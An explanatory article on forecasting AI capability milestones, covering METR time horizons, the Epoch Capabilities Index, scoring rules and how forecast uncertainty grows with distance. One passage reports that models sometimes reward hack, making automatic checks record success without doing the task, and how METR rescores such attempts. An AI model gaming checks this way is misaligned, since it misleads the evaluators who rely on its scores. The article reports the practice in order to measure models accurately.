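# Forecasting AI capability milestones from sparse, shifting and self-altering data

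## What is being forecast, and three reasons it is hard

Forecasting AI capability milestones means estimating, often years ahead, when AI systems will first reach a stated level of ability, such as writing all of a company's software or doing the work of its researchers. Research groups, online forecasting platforms and surveys of AI scientists produce such estimates. The field is young, its methods often produce conflicting estimates, and the forecast dates have moved a lot, both earlier and later.

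A recent example comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. At the time of their previous update, less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave the same milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, on how fast the AI company Anthropic was improving its models.

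Kokotajlo had changed his dates before. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland traced the year by which his colleague gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all tasks. In 2018 the date was about 2070, roughly inferred from an answer on a forecasting website. By the end of 2022 it was 2027, and by January 2026 it had moved back out to December 2030. Such swings could mean that the exercise is worthless, or that forecasters are responding to new evidence as they should. It is hard to tell which without knowing what was being forecast.

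### Milestones, dates and odds

A capability milestone is a stated level of AI performance whose date of arrival someone forecasts. The forecast depends heavily on how the milestone is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models mostly drafted and the human authors checked, illustrates this with a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Part of the gap makes sense, since a machine may be able to do a job long before employers hand it over. But Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording the question, without changing the definition, can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

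The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones that are easy to confuse. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's 50% date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher must do more than code, and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, must do more still. Other people use "timelines" to refer to quite different endpoints. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists several, including the first effects in the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

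Resolution criteria are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. "A model released before 1 July 2027 scores above 90% on this test, according to the people who run the test" is a good rule because people would agree on the answer whatever their other views. The Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to resolve. No company is likely to face the choice in the definition, so somebody will have to judge what a company would have preferred, and honest observers could disagree about that for months. The definition is still useful because it describes something people care about, which a test score may not. Loose wording causes more trouble when money or reputation is at stake. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the gaming of resolution criteria among the reasons prediction markets have been an awkward source of forecasts.

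The November forecast is also conditional, meaning it applies only if there is "no substantial deliberate slowdown" of AI development. If companies or governments do slow down and 2027 passes without the milestone, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong.

A forecast of a milestone should be a probability distribution over dates, though newspapers print a single date. The distribution gives a probability to each period and one to "never", and these add up to 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2027, 25% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 10% to 2030, 30% to the years 2031–2040 and 15% to later or never. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028. The median, the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, falls in 2030, because the probabilities add up to 45% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030. There is no average date, because some of the probability is on "never".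 Both 2028 and 2030 are accurate summaries of the same forecast. They differ because a milestone cannot arrive before today but could easily arrive decades from now, which stretches the distribution to the right.

This has caused confusion. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* around the year they thought most likely. Their medians for AGI were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. When the group released a new model some months afterwards, several newspapers compared its output with the old most likely year and reported a delay. The AI Futures Project complained that this compared two different statistics, a mode and a median. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by two to three years, but part of the apparent delay was only the gap between the two statistics.

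Probabilities for two dates are often more informative than a single date. After reading the same METR report, thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 under 50%, though not far under. If nobody slows development, thezvi would also be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Together, these statements imply a median somewhere in 2028. Thezvi and the AI Futures Project may therefore disagree by less than a year, even though their answers sound like a no and a yes.

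### What forecasters measure

In this field, a model is a trained program, now usually a large neural network that produces text and computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Training compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to train a model. Forecasters watch it because it depends on hardware and investment, which are easier to project than ideas. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that lets evaluators compare models. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so close to the top that the test no longer separates them.

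Forecasts of AI capability often use two measures that outlast single benchmarks. The first is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate (50% unless said otherwise). It measures the difficulty of the task, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

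The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each AI model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates it by combining 41 benchmarks, giving more credit for success on harder ones. The scale has no natural unit, and Epoch AI calls a score on its own "an abstract number".

Neither measure is a milestone until someone decides what score would count as an automated researcher, and people who accept the same measurements disagree about that. In a review of how well forecasters predicted AI progress in 2025, Epoch AI points out that a person can expect human-level AI to arrive late without expecting slow gains on benchmarks. Its example is Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize. Erdil has publicly argued that human-level AI is several decades away, and a crucial difference between the two is how much they think benchmark scores signify. In *The Most Important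 Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart or the scenarios built on it would suggest, and that the gap is widening. METR concedes part of this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success, and its staff call them much "cleaner" than most paid work. That difference does not settle whether the gap is widening.

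### Sparse, non-stationary, self-altering

A small formula helps to keep the three difficulties apart. Let H(t) be the time horizon of the best model at month t, and suppose that it doubles every D months. Then

log₂ H(t) = a + t/D + error

where a sets the starting level and the error term covers the scatter of individual models around the trend. Anyone who knew a and D could work out roughly when H would reach a given length.

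**Sparse** data means few independent observations. Even if the numbers a and D are stable, the forecaster has too little evidence to estimate them precisely. METR (2026) introduced an enlarged collection of 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a skilled person eight hours or longer, and the estimates for the strongest models depend heavily on those 31. Repeated runs do not solve this problem. METR runs each model six times on each task, but among tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third and failed every time on another third, so the later runs mostly repeated the first result.

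**Non-stationary** means that the process generating the observations changes. In the formula, D takes a new value after some date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and adds that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. If it did, the points from 2019 to 2023 describe a process that has stopped operating, and more points from those years would make the forecaster more confident without improving the forecast. Statisticians use the word more broadly, for any series whose average drifts, including perfectly steady growth, but the problem for milestone forecasters is a change in the rule of growth.

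**Self-altering** covers two loops. In one, which runs through the technology, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so D depends on the level H has already reached. The most discussed evidence is METR's report on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the company's scores on its in-house version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so it is unclear how far to trust the attribution.

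The other loop runs through people who read forecasts. A self-altering forecast is one whose publication changes the outcome it describes. Lifland and colleagues follow their 2027 date with a call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. If the companies complied, the milestone would come later, partly because of the forecast. The forecast could also make the milestone come sooner, if an investor or a government saw the same date and decided to spend more to get there first.

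The two loops need to be modelled differently. The technological loop would operate even if nobody published a forecast, and a modeller can at least try to write it as an equation. The human loop operates only if people see the forecast, so to model it a forecaster has to predict how they will respond, including whether they will believe it.

More data helps with sparseness, but it helps little with non-stationarity unless the data are recent, and it doesn't help with readers who change their plans. In practice the three difficulties occur together. At Anthropic, the rate of growth seems to have changed around October 2025, which is non-stationarity. METR attributes most of the change to the technological loop. The evidence is also sparse, since it covers about a year of models from one company.

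### Shorter forecasts and how to score them

From here on, "long-range forecast" means one that looks two years or more ahead. Kokotajlo's summer forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher qualifies because its median is at the end of 2028. The group's November date is too close to count, though the later part of the distribution still extends beyond two years. Two other kinds of prediction look similar but are much easier to check.

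Trajectory prediction is short-range prediction of the next values of a measured series, such as the highest ECI score next spring. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, includes simple forecasts of this type. These forecasts can be checked within months, and they don't require deciding what a score means for the world. Lifland and Erdil could therefore make the same trajectory prediction and still disagree by decades about when the milestone will arrive.

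An event prediction gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a near date, such as a particular party winning the next election or a named company releasing a model before the end of the year. Someone later checks whether the event happened and scores the prediction. Forecasting tournaments consist largely of such predictions, and specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at them, according to Astral Codex Ten.

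The standard way to mark these predictions is the Brier score: the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gave 90% to an event that happened and 30% to one that did not:

(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09  
Brier score = (0.01 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.05

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If an event happens, a 5% forecast scores 0.90 on that question, while a 40% forecast scores 0.36.

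The score means very little over two questions, but over several hundred it begins to separate skill from luck, provided the questions are independent. Questions about AI may not be. Astral Codex Ten describes top forecasters as having underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize) within the year. Some experts reply that AI capabilities rise and fall together, so a long list of misses may be one miss counted many times, which would leave few independent outcomes for scoring forecasters.

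Hardly any long-range milestone forecasts have been scored, and Sarma and colleagues name this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. An estimate of 2047 cannot be scored until the milestone arrives or the forecast's dates run out. Long-range models sometimes also imply nearer predictions, which can be checked sooner. The AI Futures Project's model, for example, implied a probability for how much AI would be speeding up AI progress by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now infer a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's figures, and they report that even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to one that large. If METR's figures are right, the model missed badly at a range of under three months. However, this is a single observation, and it rests on an estimate that outsiders cannot fully check.

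## The measurements a forecast starts from

The time horizon is an estimate from a statistical model that METR fits to the results of a couple of hundred tasks, but a forecaster who puts it into a formula treats it as a direct measurement. The ECI is also an estimate, from a different model and a much wider set of tests. An error in either number directly affects the forecast date.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

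METR measures the length of a task by timing people who do it. It hires contractors skilled in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. METR thinks these lengths are probably too long, because the contractors know much less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. It compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Where it has no reliable timings, METR uses experts' guesses or the times from its quality checks.

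METR then runs the AI model repeatedly on each task, using a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its work over many steps. An automatic check marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

The two sets of results fit together because human working time predicts success well, as METR found for the models of early 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). For each model METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones. One way to write it is

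p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h/t)))

where t is the length of the task, p(t) is the chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. Each halving of the task adds β to the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)). A success rate of 80% means log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon lies 1.39/β halvings below the 50% one.

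Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two horizons differ by a factor of about 11, or 3.4 halvings, which makes β roughly 0.4. A curve this shallow implies that the model has about a 30% chance of completing a 20-hour task, yet fails nearly one in ten five-minute tasks. It also makes the horizon sensitive to small changes in the results. If success at a given length rises from 50% to 60% and the slope stays the same, the horizon doubles.

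Some milestones require much higher reliability than 80%, but METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the 50% and 80% trends, because those two have been similar so far.

### How the ECI puts models on one scale

Evaluators rarely run every model on every benchmark, and old benchmarks are useless for new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets round this with an equation much like METR's:

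score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers estimated all the C, D and α values together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if enough other models link their benchmarks, so the researchers left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

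The equation doesn't fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving every α. The researchers set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's published index uses the same method with different numbers.

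The S-shape is also a choice, and it determines how large each step on the scale appears. Suppose someone defined a new capability score as 2 to the power C, did the same for difficulty, and took logarithms before applying the curve. Every predicted benchmark score would stay the same, but the frontier, which has risen by a steady 0.55 units a year on the original scale, would grow exponentially on the new one. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no one has a scale for AI on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of heat. Whether a new model is a "big leap" therefore depends on the measure.

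Unequal units of measurement are a good reason not to call progress "exponential" or "linear" as if that were a fact about the AI systems. They matter less for forecasting. A forecaster can manage with them as long as the series keeps to its pattern and someone can say which score corresponds to the milestone.

A single score for each model also averages over its strengths and weaknesses. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. The companies are probably training for different things. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain, and probably too high, because nearly every model scores close to zero on them, where the curve is flat.

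To give the scale some meaning, the researchers related it to METR's results:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, this gives a horizon of about 180 minutes, between the 138 and 214 minutes that METR obtained with two versions of its tasks. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Forecasters can use relations like this to estimate horizons for models that METR has not measured. The estimates are least reliable for the strongest models, because their estimated horizons are longer than any METR could check.

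### Few independent readings

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones but became an audit of the evidence instead. Its record covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Relating training compute to capability requires both numbers for the same system, and only seven of the 62 have both a training compute estimate and a METR horizon.

Collecting more systems of the same kind would not help much, because the gaps follow a pattern. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon in Costa's record. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon and 19 lack a compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026. Some of the open-weight systems lack a horizon because Costa used only the current version of METR's task suite, and METR had measured DeepSeek-R1,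 Kimi K2 Thinking and other open-weight models on the old version. The missing compute figures for recent closed models are harder to fill in because the developers keep them private.

In Costa's count, METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73.2%. That is exactly two for each of the 26 systems with a horizon, one at 50% and one at 80%. If Costa counted them this way, half of the 52 are second readings from a curve already counted. He stresses that his 62 systems are a selection, so the percentage describes his record and not all AI evaluation.

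Even 52 separate measurements would not amount to 52 independent ones, because METR uses the same tasks, the same human timings and the same way of fitting the curve for every model. If a task is easier than its stated length suggests, every model that solves it looks better than it should. When n measurements have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

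n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. With n = 52 and ρ = 0.3, that is about three. Nobody knows the true value of ρ. To estimate it, a second group would have to measure many of the same models with its own tasks, and Costa found no such overlapping programme.

An error that scales every task length by the same factor doesn't change the trend. If all of METR's task lengths were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. An error in the long tasks alone would distort the trend, because only the strong models' horizons depend on them. METR timed people on five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the lengths of the rest. If those estimates are too high, recent models look more capable than they are, old models look about right, and progress appears faster than it was.

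Changing the tasks can also alter the trend. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the horizon of the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Costa compared the old and new values for seven models on a logarithmic scale and found a slope of 1.206, which means that a doubling on the old suite corresponds to multiplying by about 2.3 on the new one. Consistent with this, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

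The estimate of 1.206 is too uncertain to use as a conversion factor. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the true stretch could be anywhere from about 2% to 39%, compared with an estimate of 21%. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a stretch of 10% would take about 31 models measured on both suites. METR re-measured 14, partly because some old models are no longer available.

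### When models outgrow the test

A task suite can measure a model's limit only if it includes tasks the model usually fails, and by early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) does not take the 12 hours literally. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein, also of METR, calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

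The interval is lopsided because METR's tasks constrain its lower end better than its upper end. The shorter tasks show that the model can do at least several hours of work. But if the model also solves many of the longest tasks, METR sees only the upper part of the S-curve, and a curve that falls to 50% at 15 hours may fit the results almost as well as one that falls to 50% at 60 hours. The January enlargement of the task suite was meant to help with this, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. For Opus 4.6, a few weeks later, it was more than five times the estimate. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called even the larger suite nearly saturated.

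The next record-holder was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, put it at roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of METR's range. METR now warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks, so the result is best read as "at least 16 hours". Entering it in a forecast as exactly 16 would make progress seem to slow just as the test reached its limit, and leaving it out would discard the newest evidence. Statistical methods for censored data can use a value known only to lie above some point, but they can't determine how far above 16 hours the model is.

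Models also sometimes cheat by making the automatic check record a success without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious attempts with software and by hand, and several people then decide whether to change the score. They could count such an attempt as a failure, because the work was not done, or leave it out, because the model might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained three different horizons depending on how it scored cheating. Such differences are unsurprising when a curve is as shallow as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, because changing the verdict on one attempt in ten can then double the horizon.

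METR published a revised set of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models. METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially on the new tasks.

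Longer tasks let a suite measure more capable models, but they make the human completion times less reliable. Timing three experts on a month-long task requires three months of skilled work, and some of them may give up. METR will probably have to rely more on estimated times, which were already the weak point of the January suite.

### Test tasks and real research

Some of the most closely watched milestones concern AI that can take over AI research. Researchers have to choose which questions to pursue and judge whether a result means anything, and neither is easy to grade automatically. In November METR tested models on two tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored these considered none useful. It also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed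 METR's move to more creative tests, said he had expected models to fall short on open-ended work.

In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A plausible explanation is that companies have improved their models a great deal through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a computer can check success quickly, as it can in these fields. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

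METR's result shows that the models of late 2026 are poor at designing evaluations, but forecasters can't extrapolate from it. If every model fails a test, the models could be improving rapidly without any effect on their scores. The first useful AI-designed evaluation might come with the next release or be years away.

Naam bases his workplace objection on figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI agents complete research tasks of various lengths. He estimates from these that the agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate is generous, because he raised it to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Using the rule of thumb that five ECI points double the horizon, he finds that the 80% horizons expected from the models' ECI scores are 41 times longer than his estimate for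 Google and 33 times longer than his estimate for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's own figures sound more encouraging than Naam's but are compatible with them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two October rates, with each placed at the geometric mean of its time range, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes and 13 minutes.

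| Rough estimate from OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Each curve has only two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the bands OpenAI reported. Still, the calculation suggests that the agents improved quickly on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not far from the pace on METR's chart, while the horizon at 80% hardly changed. So Naam's case for slow progress depends heavily on the success rate he chose.

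The appropriate success rate depends on how easily the work can be checked. If a person can check the result in a minute, an agent that succeeds half the time is very useful, because the person can run it again when it fails. If checking takes as long as doing the task, 80% may not be enough. A company that wanted to dismiss its researchers would need AI that could catch its own mistakes, so Naam's choice seems closer to right for that milestone.

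The size of the gap has several more ordinary explanations. The first is that the two sets of task lengths seem to be based on different kinds of people. METR's lengths are for people who are new to the task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. OpenAI's lengths are estimates of human working time, presumably for people who know the company's code. A full tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to about three and four times. If horizons double every four months, gaps of that size correspond to a delay of seven or eight months, compared with about 20 months for a gap of 33 times.

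The tasks also differ. OpenAI reports 79% success for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds OpenAI's figures of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. The average therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind the researchers hand over. METR has long said that horizons probably vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a 33-fold gap between its tidy problems and a company's daily work is within the range it expected.

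Naam's comparison also uses benchmark horizons that nobody has measured. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart in his article is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That ratio understates the gap, because it compares an Anthropic model from the spring with the agents OpenAI was using in the autumn, but it shows how much of Naam's figure of 33 comes from extrapolation.

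These replies explain much of why the workplace figure is lower. They are less convincing about why it might be growing more slowly, which matters more for a forecast. A constant gap delays every milestone by the same number of doublings, while a widening gap causes longer delays for more distant milestones. The best reply is that researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate at any given task length. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, measured at list prices, rose 62% from September to October. That is consistent with the reply but doesn't prove it, because researchers could also be handing over more of the same work.

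Public data from other companies would help, but Anthropic has released less detail than OpenAI. A company could run a better test by keeping a fixed set of its past research tasks, timing its staff on them, and running every new model on that set. If the 80% horizon still barely moved, the change in which tasks researchers hand over to models could not be the reason.

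## Turning a fitted curve into a date

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the date follows from one line of arithmetic:

arrival date = today + D × log₂(H\* / H₀)

D is the doubling time, H₀ is the current horizon, and H\* is the horizon at which the milestone is supposed to arrive. The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining.

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 40 hours and the milestone requires a working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon must grow 50-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, a pace of about tenfold a year, the milestone is 20 months away. At seven months per doubling, METR's original estimate for the years since 2019, it is 40 months away.

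| Target horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | 26 months | 51 months |

Tripling the target from one year to three delays the forecast date by only six to eleven months. The doubling time has a larger effect, and that effect grows the further away the target is.

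The 40 hours is a round number for the example. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Her own median forecast was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance of the horizon exceeding about 40. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

An error in the starting value moves the date by a fixed amount, however distant the target. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, which take 13 months at the fast pace and 25 at the slow one. Details of the analysis also shift the date, though by less. In March, METR (2026) described correcting a mistake in its curve fitting, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. A 20% cut to H₀ delays the milestone by about a third of a doubling time. Because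 the older models' horizons hardly changed, the correction also flattened the trend slightly, which delays the milestone further.

The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data, rather than assuming, how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises roughly with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The original GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the growth in the following two years may have been easier to achieve. That is a reason to distrust a line fitted through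 those years. A line fitted only to recent models is less affected, but METR's tasks stop far short of 2,000 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty rises for longer tasks.

### How the error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat progress as a random walk with drift. In each period the logarithm of performance rises by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next period starts from wherever the shock left it. Writing y for log₂ of the horizon,

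y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + shock

where μ is the drift and the shocks are independent with variance K².

A forecaster who has seen m past steps estimates μ by their average, and the error in that average has variance K²/m. To forecast τ steps ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest value. The shocks that have yet to happen contribute a variance of τK². The error in the drift gets multiplied by τ, so it contributes τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

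error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The uncertain slope accounts for a share τ/(τ + m) of this. That share is half when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data extend back, and more than half for longer forecasts.

This example uses 12 quarterly steps, or three years of data, and an invented value of 0.3 doublings for K. The proportions in the middle column don't depend on K.

| Distance | Share of variance due to the slope | Standard error, random walk | Standard error, ordinary regression |
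|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (τ = 4) | 25% | 0.7 doublings | 0.4 doublings |
| 2 years (τ = 8) | 40% | 1.1 doublings | 0.4 doublings |
| 3 years (τ = 12) | 50% | 1.5 doublings | 0.5 doublings |
| 6 years (τ = 24) | 67% | 2.5 doublings | 0.7 doublings |

At two years, two standard errors are a factor of about 4.6 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about eight months either side of the central date.

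The last column gives the prediction band from the standard formula for an ordinary regression line fitted to the same 13 points. On average the regression would also estimate the scatter around the line at 0.3 doublings, so the inputs match, but its band at three years is only about a third as wide as the random walk's. This is because regression assumes that a model landing above the line has no bearing on where the next one lands, whereas a shock in a random walk shifts every later value permanently.

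Real horizons contain both temporary and lasting deviations. If METR happens to pick tasks that suit one model, that error disappears with the next model. But when a new training method works, developers keep using it, so later models also benefit. A realistic band probably lies between the two columns, and closer to the wide one for forecasts of several years, because only the lasting deviations accumulate.

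If the random walk is right, measuring twice as many models over the same three years barely improves the estimate of the slope. That estimate is the average of the past steps, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by m, because everything in between cancels out. Only a longer history makes it much more precise, and the formula assumes that the drift stayed the same throughout that history. A forecaster who trusts only the data since 2024 has under three years of it, so error in the slope is already the main source of uncertainty in a forecast for 2030.

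### Different curves through the same points

All this assumes steady exponential growth, which is a straight line when the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale. An S-shaped curve starts out the same way but then levels off. On a superexponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

METR's results don't settle which shape is right. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted online, estimated the abilities of the models and the difficulties of the tasks together, much as examiners do with pupils and questions. It tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. They fitted the data about equally well, including on a measure of how well each predicts results held out of the fit. The dates they gave for a 50% horizon were another matter:

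| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic, faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law, faster or slower | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-shaped | almost never | almost never |

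The ranges are 95% intervals. The dates come from models up to GPT-5.2 and newer releases would shift them, but the point here is how far apart they are. Excluding the S-curve, the dates from the different shapes span ten months for the one-month horizon and two and a half years for the 125-year one. Each interval is calculated as if its own shape were correct, so it omits uncertainty about the shape. For example, the exponential row's intervals exclude the central dates of both the quadratic and the power law. The intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human working times as exactly known.

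The reanalysis also fitted a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data barely constrained it. A METR researcher replied that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would count against some of the other curves, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. Refitting with the older models included still did not distinguish between the four curves.

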